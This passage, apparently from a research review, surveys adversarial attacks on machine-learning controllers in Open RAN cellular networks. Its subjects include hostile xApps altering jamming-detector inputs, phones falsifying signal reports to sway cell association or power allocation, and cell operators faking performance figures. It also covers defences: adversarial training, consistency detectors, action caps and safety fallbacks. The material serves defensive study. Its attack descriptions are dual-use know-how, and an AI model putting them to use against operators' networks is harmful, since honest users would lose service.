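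The tests did not include an attacker who also knows the autoencoder. Such an attacker could calculate gradients through both neural networks and look for shifts that the autoencoder fails to remove. The paper acknowledges that earlier work in computer vision found defences of this kind ineffective, but argues that attackers rarely know every component in a base station. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary phone, but less so for an attacker with a copy of the operator's software.

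All the autoencoder's layers are linear and the narrowest has 16 units, so its output can depend on at most 16 independent combinations of the input. The system that Manoj and colleagues attacked has 40 position coordinates. If the devices' positions are independent, an autoencoder of this size must lose some detail even when every report is honest. An attack counts as successful only if the allocated powers exceed the base station's limit. Moving all positions towards their average could prevent that while making the allocation less suited to each device, so an operator would need to compare the devices' data rates as well as the attack's success rate.

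Newer work has moved away from training on specific attacks. ORAN-DEFEND trained its autoencoder only on clean observations, but tested it against planted triggers rather than false positions.

### An attack on defended O-RAN applications

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja et al., 2025) tests whether common defences stop an attacker who does not know the model. The attacker is a hostile xApp or rApp, or an outsider who has gained access to the network's internal data. Unlike a phone, it can observe the target's inputs and decisions, and can use faulty access settings to alter the shared data that the target reads.

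One target was an xApp that detects jamming from spectrograms, which are pictures of the radio spectrum. Gajjar and colleagues ran it on a working LTE and 5G testbed. The attacker trains a copy of the xApp on observed inputs and decisions, then uses the copy to compute one fixed pattern of changes for all later spectrograms. A single pattern is needed because an xApp has to act within a second, and computing a new change for each spectrogram took 1.4 seconds with one type of copy and 4 seconds with another. With the slower copy, 87.5% of the spectrograms would have passed unchanged.

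The best copy matched the xApp's decisions 99.6% of the time. With the largest permitted changes, the fixed pattern computed on that copy lowered the undefended xApp's accuracy to 37%. Random guessing between jamming and no jamming would give 50% accuracy, which the researchers use as the threshold for a successful attack.

They then tried two defences. Adversarial training added 10,500 altered spectrograms to 1,500 unaltered ones. Defensive distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an earlier one, which smooths the model's decision boundary and leaves the attacker less gradient to follow. Neither stopped the attack, but both forced the attacker to make larger changes. The average change had to grow by 0.05 to overcome distillation and by 0.16, to 0.35, to overcome adversarial training. This implies about 0.19 for an undefended model, so adversarial training nearly doubled the change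 the attacker needed. The paper's main experiment suggests an even larger improvement, since the undefended xApp's accuracy had already dropped to 37% at a change of 0.16.

If the inputs run from 0 to 1, as the sizes of the changes suggest, a change of 0.35 is more than a third of the range, and a check on the incoming data might detect it. The result therefore shows that these defences make an attack harder, although it still works. However, the test favoured the defender because the researchers generated the altered training examples with the same type of copy that the attacker used. A real operator would not know which type to choose.

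The attacker copied the defended model's decisions and used the copy's gradient instead of the model's own, which is probably why distillation failed. Copying the model would be difficult for a phone, which sees only its own service. Results were similar for the second target, an rApp that switches cells off to save energy. Adversarial training generally protected it better than distillation, though distillation was better against small changes.

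Both targets are classifiers with a correct answer for every input, and neither was trained by reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about regularised training for cell association, which Gajjar and colleagues did not test.

### Energy and computing time

Training with attacks takes extra computation. Finding the worst case for one training example with ten steps of PGD takes about ten extra forward and backward passes through the neural network. An efficient version of Zhang and colleagues' linear bounds takes only a constant factor more computation than an ordinary pass. Regularisation doesn't change the size of the policy, so the trained policy needs no more time or energy per decision. An autoencoder adds a small calculation to every decision.

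In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of a different kind of defence, against poisoned training data. Their method splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs by vote, so a poisoned example can influence only one vote.

The experiments used a standard set of 50,000 training images instead of radio data, split into parts with one model trained on each. With 15 parts, the models classified about 80% of test images correctly. With 500 parts, each model had only about 100 training images, and accuracy was around 50%. Using 500 parts also took over 200 watt-hours more energy, an increase of more than 10%. The share of poisoned images had no clear effect on energy use, because the method processes poisoned and clean images in the same way.

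The 10% is the difference between two settings of the same defence. Losada and colleagues give no figure for a single undefended model, so their experiment does not show how much the defence reduces performance overall. It is also weak evidence about defences against false reports, which work differently. For a voting defence, the added computation during operation may matter more, since every decision requires an output from all the models. Losada and colleagues warn that such methods may not meet O-RAN's time limits.

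### Lies beyond the training limit

All of these methods prepare a policy for errors up to a certain size. A phone can report any RSRP between -140 and -44 dBm, a range of 96 dB, but the Intel experiments allowed changes of only up to 21 dB. The penalty does not restrict what the policy does outside its permitted set.

Training a policy to tolerate larger measurement errors also forces it to ignore real differences in signal strength. Suppose one phone receives cell A at -90 dBm and cell B at -108 dBm, and another receives them the other way round. If each reading can be wrong by 9 dB, both phones can report -99 dBm for both cells. The controller then receives identical reports and must treat the phones alike, although A is 63 times stronger for one and B is 63 times stronger for the other. A policy whose decision never changed within this 9 dB limit would have to choose the same cell for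 both phones, even when they report honestly.

This conflict may affect the connection manager less than it would a controller that handles every device. The connection manager reassigns only cell-edge devices, so it can give more weight to load without losing much signal quality.

A developer could instead train the policy against one phone that reports arbitrary measurements while every other phone reports accurately. The permitted set would then contain every possible value for that phone's four readings and only the true values for the other phones' readings. Neither Intel defence used such a set. This training could stop the malicious phone from changing decisions about other devices, but the controller still could not determine which cell should serve that phone. In the two-cell example, the harm came from the malicious phone's own connection, which slowed the three devices already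 in cell A.

### True reports of conditions the device caused

Robust training helps even less when the reports are true. If the attacker shields the phone's antenna, as in the two-cell example, the true state changes along with the observation. The controller already makes the correct decision for that state, so the penalty has nothing to correct.

The same applies to a phone that moves back and forth between two cells or generates traffic to fill one of them. Other models cover changes in the true state. Zhang and colleagues mention robust Markov decision processes, where the attacker changes how the environment responds to an action, and two-player games, where the opponent's own actions change the state. Training against simulated malicious phones that move and load cells would follow the second model. The policy could then learn, for instance, to leave some capacity spare, but this would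 reduce service to honest users whenever no attacker was present.

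## Checking reports and limiting the controller's actions

Besides training a policy to tolerate false measurements, an operator can check the reports it receives and limit the actions it can take. A consistency check can compare each report with other evidence about the device before the policy uses it. Limits on the controller's actions can restrict the harm from a wrong decision, even if nobody has noticed the false report.

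### What a report can be compared with

A check is useful only if it includes something the device cannot easily set. The base station knows its own transmit power and which blocks of frequency and time it has granted to each device. It can measure how strongly a device's signal arrives and with what delay. Other nearby devices report on the same cells, and the operator knows where its cells are.

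In an earlier example, a phone reported a neighbouring cell at -90 dBm and its own at -95 dBm, although it received the neighbour at -105 dBm. Suppose the delay of the phone's signal puts it about 80 metres from its own cell, while the neighbouring cell is 500 metres away. The operator then has a reason to doubt the readings, because they fit the position badly. But the operator could not reject them outright, because a wall between the phone and its own cell could produce the same readings.

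*Applying Machine Learning on RSRP-based Features for False Base Station Detection* (2022) uses a comparison of this kind to find false base stations. In a simulated network of 12 cells, it combines the signal strengths that phones report with the locations of the cells. A false station changes the radio conditions, so the reports deviate from their usual pattern. The phones in this study are honest, and a false station can affect many of their reports at once. A lying phone, however, falsifies only its own reports, and its owner can choose consistent values, for instance by copying what an accomplice measures elsewhere in the cell.

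### Comparing a device's signal with the network's records

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) ran the experiment closest to an attack by a hostile phone, described in *Cross-Layer Detection of Wireless Misbehavior Using 5G RAN Telemetry and Operational Metadata*. They built a small 5G network with one base station, two commercial phones and a software-defined radio that acted as the malicious device. The radio stayed properly connected and sent valid control messages, but misbehaved in what it transmitted.

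The researchers compared three kinds of data from the base station: radio measurements, scheduling records and the device's configuration. They marked a sample as inconsistent if a normal transmission could not plausibly produce that combination. For example, energy in a resource block that the base station had not granted to any device is inconsistent with the scheduling records.

| What the device did | Intensity | Inconsistent samples |
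|---|---|---|
| Behaved normally | | under 1% |
| Transmitted with too much power | 2 dB | 9–12% |
| Transmitted with too much power | 4 dB | 18–24% |
| Gradually shifted its timing | 0.4 units per minute | 11–14% |
| Gradually shifted its timing | 0.9 units per minute | 35–41% |
| Sent bursts without permission | 2.5% of the time | 17–21% |
| Sent bursts without permission | 5% of the time | 48–53% |

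These percentages suggest that an alarm could work, although they are not detection rates and the study does not test an alarm. The base station took 20 radio measurements per second. If each were checked, ten seconds would contain at most about two inconsistent samples in normal use and about 20 under the weakest attack. An alarm set to go off at ten inconsistent samples would separate the two cases, provided that inconsistencies in normal use do not come in clusters.

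The timing result would probably not hold in a working network. The devices in the experiment did not move, so any steady change in timing was suspicious. If a unit is the standard 5G timing step, it corresponds to about 39 metres at the testbed's settings. The faster drift would then match that of a device moving away at 35 metres per minute, which is less than half of normal walking pace, so a phone carried by someone walking slowly would produce much the same drift.

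The comparison for the unpermitted bursts also used a separate spectrum monitor. The paper presents its method as needing only the base station's own data, but an operator without such monitors might see a weaker detection signal.

None of the three manipulations involves a false report. The power check compares the strength of the device's signal at the base station with the channel quality indicator, which the device supplies, so a dishonest device could adjust the indicator to match. A similar comparison could still discourage false reports, because the operator has reason to be suspicious if a phone reports a very poor channel while its signal arrives strongly. To avoid suspicion, the phone would have to transmit more weakly and accept a slower upload.

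Base stations can also check pilots, because a malicious user who copies another user's pilot adds energy to the base station's estimate of the radio path. *Detecting Malicious Pilot Contamination in Multiuser Massive MIMO Using Decision Trees* (da Cruz, Silva and colleagues, 2025) simulated this attack and trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to detect it. A single test was enough, which raises an alarm if the energy exceeds 1.289 on a scale where an honest user's estimate averages about 1.

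The threshold works because the base station has many antennas. With 256 antennas, chance typically changes an honest user's energy by about 6%, while a copy at half the victim's power raises the average energy to 1.5. The tree detected such copies reliably and gave no false alarms. With fewer than about 150 antennas, it began to miss some copies.

In the simulation, signals from all honest users arrive with the same average strength. In a real cell, strength depends on position, so the base station would need a separate baseline for each user. The test also flags only excess energy. A device that sends its own pilot at half the agreed amplitude, to make its channel look worse, cuts the energy to a quarter and passes the test.

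### Detectors for falsified network data

Other detectors look at the key performance indicators (KPIs) that base stations send to the near-real-time RIC, such as data rates and the use of resource blocks. *KPI Poisoning* (Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has compromised part of a base station or can alter messages on the E2 interface, and a phone has neither kind of access.

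The researchers emulated three base stations and 50 devices for three hours. Every second they recorded each device's uplink and downlink data rates, resource blocks and packets per second. They then replaced some records with random values. To generate these, they fitted a statistical distribution to each selected device's data and multiplied its mean and covariance by 1.2 to 1.5.

An LSTM trained to tell the false records from the genuine ones detected between 62% and 99% of the false ones. The detection rate was higher when the false values were larger and when the LSTM could examine more successive records. Messages that fail the check reach the xApps with a warning label, and each xApp determines how to handle them.

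The check takes 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is too slow for an xApp that acts every 10 milliseconds but fast enough for most others. Waiting for more evidence takes much longer. At one record per second, ten false records take ten seconds to arrive, and the controller may have made many decisions by then.

The test may also have been easier than a real attack. Genuine data rates usually change gradually, but random draws can jump from one second to the next. If the draws were independent, the LSTM may have learned partly to recognise these jumps. An attacker who multiplied every true value by 1.2 would keep the changes gradual and might be harder to catch.

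A phone can change the six figures only by changing the traffic it sends and receives, so they remain accurate. Because they do not include signal strength, the detector would pick up a false RSRP report only through its effects, such as a drop in data rate after the network moved the phone to a worse cell.

*Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) studies a dishonest cell operator in a network shared by several companies, each of which earns money for the devices it serves. The operator falsifies its cell's KPIs so that the traffic-steering xApps predict better service there than devices would actually get.

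The attacker trains a copy of the prediction model and uses HopSkipJump, the trial-and-error method described earlier, to find suitable false values. In a simulation with six cells and 50 devices, the dishonest cell served 10.6 devices on average instead of 4.3. The paper calls this 248.5% greater, but it is 2.5 times as many devices, an increase of about 150%. Nearly all the gain came from one neighbouring cell, which fell from 14.3 devices to 8.2.

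The researchers also built a monitor called MARRS. It learns what honest reports look like and works as follows.

1. For each cell, an autoencoder compresses a short series of 11 figures. These include the cell's data rate, the number of devices that arrive and leave, and the average and spread of its devices' signal strengths.
2. MARRS combines this compressed description with the average description of all other cells.
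3. A second autoencoder uses the combination to reconstruct the cell's original figures.
4. If the reconstruction differs too much from the report, MARRS marks the report as untrusted.

Data from other cells help to check a cell's reports, because a device that arrives in one cell has usually left another, and a dishonest cell can change only its own report of the move.

MARRS flagged every false report in the test, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. These results and its 99.2% accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of honest reports. The same calculation gives false alarm rates of 15 to 25% for three simpler detectors. When MARRS classified several consecutive reports together, it raised no false alarms but missed some attacks.

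It is less clear how much the other cells' data contribute. The paper reports that the version without them has an accuracy of 91.7%, a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 93.2%, and no missed attacks. These figures contradict each other, because a detector that misses no attacks must be at least as accurate as it is precise. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms, which an operator who has never seen the attack could not do.

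MARRS would be much less sensitive to a phone that sends false reports. In a cell with eight devices, a phone that raises its reported RSRP by 15 dB shifts the cell's average by only 1.9 dB, which ordinary movement could also cause. If the monitor raised an alarm, the alarm would identify the cell rather than the phone, and the operator might distrust a cell that isn't at fault.

A version for devices would have to compare each phone's figures with those of nearby cells and phones. Mayhoub and colleagues mention a similar proposed system, in which one xApp assesses the risk from each device, another looks for misbehaviour and an rApp manages the response. Such live checks are still unusual. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) reviews several earlier protections for xApp data and finds that they mostly retrain the model or validate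 data offline.

### Limits that hold whatever the input

A consistency check will miss some false reports. Limiting the controller's actions can reduce the damage they do, even if no one knows which device sent them.

In the earlier power example, a base station divided 10 W between two devices with equal channels, and one of them obtained 8 W by claiming a quarter of its true gain. The operator could cap each device at 6 W, or ignore the reported gains and always give each device 5 W. Both limits protect the honest neighbour, but they also reduce the power given to a device whose channel really is that weak.

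| Rule | Rate of the honest neighbour when a device lies | Rate of a device that really has a weak channel |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| At most 6 W per device | 2.32 | 1.32 |
| Always 5 W per device | 2.58 | 1.17 |

The neighbour's rate would be 2.58 if nobody lied. With a tighter limit, the neighbour keeps more of this rate, but the base station can do less to help a device that needs more power. The operator has to decide on this trade-off in advance.

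A limit on the number of devices per cell would work similarly for cell association. In the example where an attack put 23 devices in a cell with a capacity of 4, each device got 0.17. With a limit of 12, each connected device would get 0.33. The base station can enforce this limit reliably because it counts its own connections. But the other 11 devices would need another cell within range, and the limit could turn away honest users when a crowd gathers.

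Such limits are dependable only if the controller cannot exceed them. Many learned controllers are only trained to stay within them. For example, the slicing controller in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* earns a lower reward when it misses a service guarantee, which discourages decisions that miss the guarantee but does not rule them out.

*Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks* (2021) adds a second neural network that converts the policy's output into an allocation within the system's capacity. The resulting system had no violations of the resource limits, compared with more than 12% for two alternatives. But the second network is also trained, so an unusual input could conceivably make it fail. A fixed formula, such as the softmax that made one power controller's outputs add up to its budget, does not have this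 weakness.

### Repairing plans that break the rules

An operator can also correct the controller's decision before carrying it out. Zafari and colleagues tested this in a cell-free network, where several access points serve users together instead of each covering its own cell. The access points also work like a radar, where some send signals towards objects and others receive the echoes.

The simulated network has eight access points, ten users and four objects to track. Each access point reports how well it receives the users, how strongly pairs of users would interfere with each other, and how well it can sense the objects. A graph neural network, trained to imitate an exact optimiser, then decides which access points serve which users and track which objects.

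The plan can assign at most four users and objects at a time to a transmitting access point, because each access point has four radio chains, the circuits that drive its antennas. An access point cannot transmit and listen for echoes at once. The plan also cannot put two users on the same access point if their reported interference exceeds a threshold, and it must give every tracked object at least one transmitter and one receiver.

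Without any attack, 73% of the neural network's plans broke at least one rule, even though its individual decisions were fairly accurate. A plan consists of 156 yes-or-no decisions, and the network makes each one without checking whether they fit together. If each decision were independently correct 99% of the time, only about a fifth of plans would contain no mistake. In a separate test, adding one random link to each optimal plan made 93% of the plans infeasible, while a standard accuracy score stayed at 0.995.

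The most common fault was assigning an access point more work than its radio chains could handle. Zafari and colleagues repaired the plans by finding the feasible plan closest to the neural network's preferences:

maximise the sum of (2p - 1) × v over all decisions

Here p is the network's confidence that a link should exist, and v is 1 if the repaired plan includes the link and 0 otherwise. Suppose an access point with four radio chains has five planned links, with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.55. Keeping them would add 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 to the sum, so the repair drops the link that adds the least.

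Infeasible plans had only 1.17 excess links on average, so the repair changed little. The repaired plans kept 99.95% of the optimal score. A simpler method that deletes the least certain offending links and fills any gaps kept 99.91%.

In the next test, one access point could send false reports, multiplying its values by up to 32. An operator might notice this in practice. Exaggerating its signal to the users gained it at most 0.2 extra users on average. False reports about sensing and interference did much more damage.

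| What the access point reported | Infeasible plans | After repair | After repair and cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 73% | 0% | |
| False sensing strength | 96% | 0% | |
| Too little interference between users | 84% | 12% | 4% |

The repair fixed every rule violation caused by false sensing values because none of the rules depends on those values. The values affect only the objective, the score that the plan is meant to maximise. The attack can still do harm because a plan that obeys all the rules can give the tracking work to the wrong access point.

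Interference values, by contrast, are part of a rule. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two users actually interfere at 0.8, but the malicious access point reports 0.2. The repair compares 0.2 with 0.5 and lets the access point serve both users. The plan is feasible according to the reports, but the two transmissions disrupt each other.

To detect this false reporting, the server compares the reports of all eight access points, which cover the same pairs of users. It flags any access point whose value is more than one median absolute deviation (the median distance of the values from their median) below the group's median. It then raises the flagged values towards those of the group.

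For example, suppose the seven honest access points report 0.55, 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.65 for a pair, and the liar reports 0.10. The median is 0.595 and the median absolute deviation is 0.03, which puts the cut-off at 0.565. This flags both the liar and the honest access point that reported 0.55. A single pair is therefore weak evidence, and the low false-alarm rate in the study presumably comes from combining many pairs (ten users form 45).

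The check identified the malicious access point about 99.5% of the time, with about 1% false alarms. Slightly falsified reports could still pass the check, but according to Zafari and colleagues they hardly affect the network. When two access points colluded, 91% of plans were infeasible before repair. Taking the median of eight reports tolerates a few false ones, but it would fail if most of the access points sent false reports.

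A hostile phone could exploit the same difference between rules and objectives. If a rule lets a device join only cells it receives above a certain strength, the phone can make a suitable cell appear forbidden, or an unsuitable one appear allowed, by misreporting that strength. It cannot alter a power budget or a limit on the number of devices per cell, because the base station keeps those figures.

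The cross-check is harder to transfer because only the phone measures how strongly it receives each cell, whereas the access points give the server eight descriptions of the same pair of users. Several base stations could measure the phone's transmissions and compare the results, but they would have to listen for a phone they do not serve, and the phone could still change its transmit power or shield its antenna. The comparison would work best against a phone that sends false reports about one cell and behaves normally towards the others.

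### Safety layers and fallback rules

Safe reinforcement learning prevents a policy from taking actions that are likely to cause serious harm. In radio networks, researchers have applied it mainly to antenna tilt and slicing, to protect users while a policy is still learning or when conditions change. A similar mechanism might also stop a decision based on a false report.

Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, add a safety layer to a policy that divides bandwidth between video, voice and virtual-reality gaming every 100 milliseconds. The layer uses a separate model to predict the delay that each service would experience. If a predicted delay exceeds its limit, the layer replaces the policy's choice with the closest allocation that the model considers safe:

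minimise ½ × (distance between the new and the original allocation)²

subject to predicted delay ≤ limit

SafeSlice reduced violations of the delay limit by up to 93% compared with the other methods in the study. The tests included traffic levels absent from the policy's training and a delay limit for gaming that was lowered from 10 to 5 milliseconds. SafeSlice did relatively worse after the limit was lowered, perhaps because the predictions had a typical error of 4.4 milliseconds, almost as large as the new limit.

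Nagib and colleagues did not test false inputs. The delay model and the policy both use each service's recent share of the traffic, so a false figure would mislead both. If an attacker made gaming traffic appear lower than it was, the policy might allocate too little bandwidth, and the safety layer might approve the decision.

An older safety shield for antenna tilt has the same limitation. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation of 21 cells and 2,000 devices. At each step, a learned policy and an established rule each propose tilting a cell's antenna up, down or not at all. One version of the shield predicts how each proposal would affect coverage and signal quality and picks the better one. From the start of training, the shielded policy performed about as well as the established rule, while the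 unshielded policy began much worse.

The learned policy, the rule and the predictor depend on the same indicators of coverage, capacity and quality. Aumayr and colleagues did not falsify any of these indicators. In a real network, coverage figures would probably come at least partly from phones' reports, so a group of hostile phones could influence both proposals and the choice between them.

The second version of the shield follows the rule with a probability that starts near 1 and falls as the policy improves. The probability never rises, so this version protects the network during early training but would not return control to the rule during a later attack. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids risky experiments by learning from data recorded under a safe rule.

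Work on slicing often uses a switch to a fallback policy. *OnSlicing* (2021) adds up the violations in the current period and hands control to a conventional policy for the rest of the period when

cost so far + expected cost under the fallback > permitted cost

Suppose the permitted cost is 10 and the fallback would probably add 3 by the end of the period. The learned policy can continue while its accumulated cost is 7 or less. If the cost reaches 7.5, the fallback takes over with 2.5 left before the limit, and the total would probably end at about 10.5.

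*Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (2022) found that a similar switch reduced violations from as much as 15% to about 1%. The switch also increased resource use, because the fallback meets its guarantees by reserving more than the learned policy would.

No study of safe learning for antenna tilt or slicing appears to have tested its safety layer with false measurements. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists safe learning and adversarial robustness as separate topics, which reflects their separate development in research. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) recommends continuously checking whether the conditions behind a decision still hold, including the state of the network and the actions of other controllers. These checks would help with outdated information, but a controller usually learns about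 these conditions from the same measurements that a malicious device could falsify.

Al-Eryani's work on measurement attacks implies that a switch to a fallback is only as reliable as the measurements it uses, so it must use some measurements that the devices cannot manipulate.

Falling back to the strongest-cell rule would not help in the two-cell example, because that rule also puts the newcomer in the crowded cell A. A better fallback for a suspicious device would ignore its reports and use only what the base stations can measure themselves, such as their load and how well they receive the device's signal.

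A malicious phone might also try to trigger the fallback. If the fallback applies to the whole network, one device sending obviously false reports could keep every user on a less efficient policy. Applying the fallback only to the suspicious device would limit this, but a legitimate phone in a basement could then get worse service because its readings look unusual.

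## What the simulations include and leave out

Researchers ran most of the experiments described so far in simulators. Every simulator leaves out parts of a real network, which can make an attack look more or less harmful than it would be in practice. The table compares the designs of the main attack experiments. Its last column lists the data or software known to be public.

| Study | Simulated network | Controller | What changes | Who changes it | What the attacker knows | Public material |
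|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing O-RAN Security* | 6 cells, 50 devices; simulator not named | Cell association | RSRP of 10, 20 or all devices, or the neural network's inputs | Jammer or hostile xApp | Weights, or only the design | |
| Chakma and Choi | 6 neighbouring cells | Handover | RSRP and other inputs, at chosen moments | Someone who can edit the inputs | Weights | |
| Chen and colleagues | mobile-env | Association policy with a backdoor | One device's measurements | The device | The trigger | Simulator |
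| Aizikovich and colleagues | 6 cells, 50 devices; simulator linked to O-RAN software | Traffic steering | One cell's performance figures | Dishonest cell operator | A copy of the model | Testbed |
| Manoj and colleagues | 4 cells, 20 devices | Power allocation | All devices' positions | Transmitter of fake satellite signals | Weights or a similar model; all positions | Data and neural networks |
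| Kim and colleagues | 1 base station, 3 devices, random channel gains | Power allocation | Gains of one device or all | Device or outside transmitter | A substitute model; channel gains | |
| Le and colleagues | 1 base station, 8 or 16 devices | User scheduling | The attackers' own channel information | One or more devices | Weights | |
| Ergu and colleagues | 4 base stations, 40 devices; data from the Colosseum emulator | Resource blocks | The policy's inputs | Someone who can edit the inputs | Weights | |
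| Shi and Sagduyu | 1 base station, 3 honest users | Slicing | Requests for service | One device | Which blocks are free | |

In four of the nine experiments, an ordinary device can make the changes, but each experiment also assumes something that helps the attacker. Chen and colleagues assume that someone has already planted a backdoor. Kim and colleagues assume the attacker knows the channel gains, and Le and colleagues assume the attackers have a copy of the policy. Shi and Sagduyu's attacker needs no model, but the base station accepts whatever priority the attacker claims. None of the nine experiments tests the simplest attack on cell association, in which one phone reports false RSRP to a learned controller that has no backdoor.

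Earlier work has a similar gap. Aizikovich and colleagues list eight studies of attacks on O-RAN and defences against them. The attacker is a user device in four of these, but in three of those it tries to overload the network rather than mislead a model with false measurements.

The testbed that Aizikovich and colleagues published would suit the missing test. It connects a network simulator to the open-source RIC software from the O-RAN Software Community. The simulated cells and devices send their figures to this software and carry out the handovers it orders. To run the test, a researcher would have to falsify one device's report instead of one cell's figures.

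### Timing and delay

Some of the experiments don't simulate time passing. Kim and colleagues draw a new random set of channel gains for each case, and *Enhancing O-RAN Security* uses five fixed layouts in which nobody moves. The controller makes its decisions once, and the researchers measure the result. In a real network, new reports keep arriving, so the controller might soon correct a wrong decision. In that respect, these experiments overstate the harm, but they also understate it by leaving out an attacker who repeats the false report or adapts it to the controller's last decision.

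Simulators that include time usually advance and take readings in fixed steps, as mobile-env does. If a real network waits 0.3 seconds before a handover and the simulator's steps last a second, the simulator cannot distinguish a false reading that lasts 0.1 seconds from one that lasts a full second, so it overstates the effect of brief false reports. However, real phones also commonly send a report when a condition is met, such as a neighbour's signal overtaking the serving cell's. A malicious phone can falsely report that the condition is met at any time, which a simulator with fixed reporting times does not allow.

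Most simulators also pass measurements to the controller instantly. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured the real delay in a laboratory network. An xApp that used four performance figures needed about 56 milliseconds to receive them, make a decision and send it back. Receiving the figures took 52 milliseconds, and running the neural network took 2.4. A second version, which used pictures of the radio spectrum, needed 546 milliseconds, long enough for a phone in a car travelling at 30 metres per second to move 16 metres.

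A controller that works with old measurements performs worse even when every report is honest. Its advantage over a simple rule is then smaller, so an attack has less of that advantage to remove. Delay also hinders an attacker who has to calculate changes from current data, and it slows down one who works by trial and error. It has less effect on a phone that sends the same false value every time.

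### From one report to the controller's input

The xApp in *Enhancing O-RAN Security* receives each device's RSRP readings separately. But according to Mayhoub and colleagues, xApps mostly use the base station's performance figures, which can combine data from many devices.

The effect of one false report depends on how the reports are combined. Suppose a cell has eight devices with a capacity of 4 each, and one of them reports 0.5. The average falls only to 3.56, but the minimum falls to 0.5. A simulation that doesn't combine the reports therefore overstates the influence of a single device on a controller that uses averages. If the controller uses the minimum, one false report can have its full effect. Combining the reports also hides which device sent the false value, which can make the attacker harder to find.

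Simplified radio conditions can also make a false report harder to detect. In a real network, neighbouring subcarriers usually have similar gains, so a large drop on only one would look odd. If Kim and colleagues drew the gains independently, such a drop would look normal in their simulation. Their formula-based attack concentrates its changes on one subcarrier where it can, so a real base station might detect it more easily.

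In the position experiments, Manoj and colleagues calculated a separate set of false positions for each of the four cells. In a real network, all four neural networks would probably receive the same positions, and a set designed to overload one cell might have little effect on the others. The results therefore show how easily an attacker can overload one chosen cell, but not whether the attacker could overload all four at once.

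The researchers also selected the 500 test layouts so that the neural networks' outputs stayed within the power limit when the positions were correct. This selection is why there were no violations without an attack, and the violation rate could be higher for unselected layouts.

### Other users and the operator

The simulated networks have between 3 and 50 devices, while a near-real-time RIC can affect the service of hundreds or even thousands, according to Aizikovich and colleagues. Small simulations exaggerate an attack's effect on network-wide figures, but not necessarily its effect on the attacker's neighbours. If a hostile phone slows down eight neighbours, they make up 16% of a network of 50 devices, which is enough to lower the coverage rate. In a network of 1,000 devices they make up 0.8%, and the coverage rate would hardly move even if all eight lost their connection. The slowdown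 is equally bad for the eight neighbours in both networks.

The connection manager's simulation also has every connected device downloading constantly. Real phones are idle much of the time, so an attack that only moves devices between cells would do less harm in practice than in the simulation.

Simulations leave out users who complain about slow connections and engineers who investigate. Real operators can change settings, restart a controller or block a subscription, so simulations overstate the damage from a long attack that users notice. A phone that sends false reports is easier to block than a jammer because it sends them under a subscription. But the operator first has to notice the problem, which may not show up in the network's total capacity, and trace it to the right phone.

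### What one device could do

Two assumptions separate most of these attackers from the owner of an ordinary phone: they know the model, or they control many measurements.

Habler and colleagues list the capabilities a user device could have in an attack on O-RAN. The device can change the data it sends, and it can observe some of the controller's decisions because they affect it. Its owner may know roughly what the model does and which kinds of measurement it uses. The list does not include access to the model's weights, internal scores or training data.

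By the same analysis, an attack that follows the model's gradient requires exact knowledge of the model and its training data. An attacker who uses a substitute model instead needs a dataset statistically similar to the training data. A phone collects measurements only from the places it visits, so its data is unlikely to represent all the devices in a network.

Someone could still obtain the model. If a vendor sells the same xApp to several operators, for example, a copy leaked from one might help to attack the others. *Enhancing O-RAN Security* suggests running the xApp in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that other software cannot read. This would make the weights harder to steal, but it cannot hide a design the developer has already published, which is enough for the substitute-model attack. *Enhancing O-RAN Security* also points out that an enclave does not protect against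 false measurements.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy even for a well-equipped attacker. *Enhancing O-RAN Security* acknowledges that a jammer would more likely affect only the devices in one area than all devices. Millán Santos and colleagues describe their fixed pattern of position shifts as more realistic than earlier attacks, but the attacker must still change the positions that many devices report.

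The traffic-steering case in *FRAME* allows for a botnet. It assumes manipulated traffic, which malicious software in ordinary apps could generate on many phones. Falsifying RSRP is harder because the modem's software writes the measurement reports, and apps normally cannot change them. The attacker would need to compromise the modems or buy modified devices. To match the smaller partial attack on the connection manager, the attacker would need to control a fifth of all devices in the area.

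With one modified phone and no copy of the model, an attacker could still try several things:

- report a cell as weaker than it is, to stay in a crowded one
- claim a poor channel, in the hope of receiving more power
- request service that the phone does not need

The attacker would have to guess how the controller reacts and could not see how much harm the attack did. The attack would probably do most of its harm to devices in the same cell, or to those the base station serves at the same time as the attacker's phone.

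### Hostile xApps in the laboratory

Two studies by overlapping research teams tested attacks on a different kind of learned controller, an xApp that detects radio interference. In both studies, the attacker is a hostile xApp on the same RIC. It is built with full knowledge of the detector's neural network and changes the stored data before the detector reads it.

In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulate the base station in software and use a small web server in place of the RIC's shared database, though they call the system a laboratory testbed. The detector classifies a picture of the signal as showing no interference, interference that sweeps across frequencies, or interference at a constant frequency. The simulated base station responds to sweeping interference by using a slower, more robust transmission format,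 and to constant interference by switching to another frequency.

The detector classified 99.9% of 2,400 simulated test pictures correctly. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero while changing each pixel by at most 4%. FGSM reduced it only to about a third, as expected from guessing among three classes. Misclassifications led the base station to choose the wrong response, which lowered the average capacity in simulations with up to 100 users.

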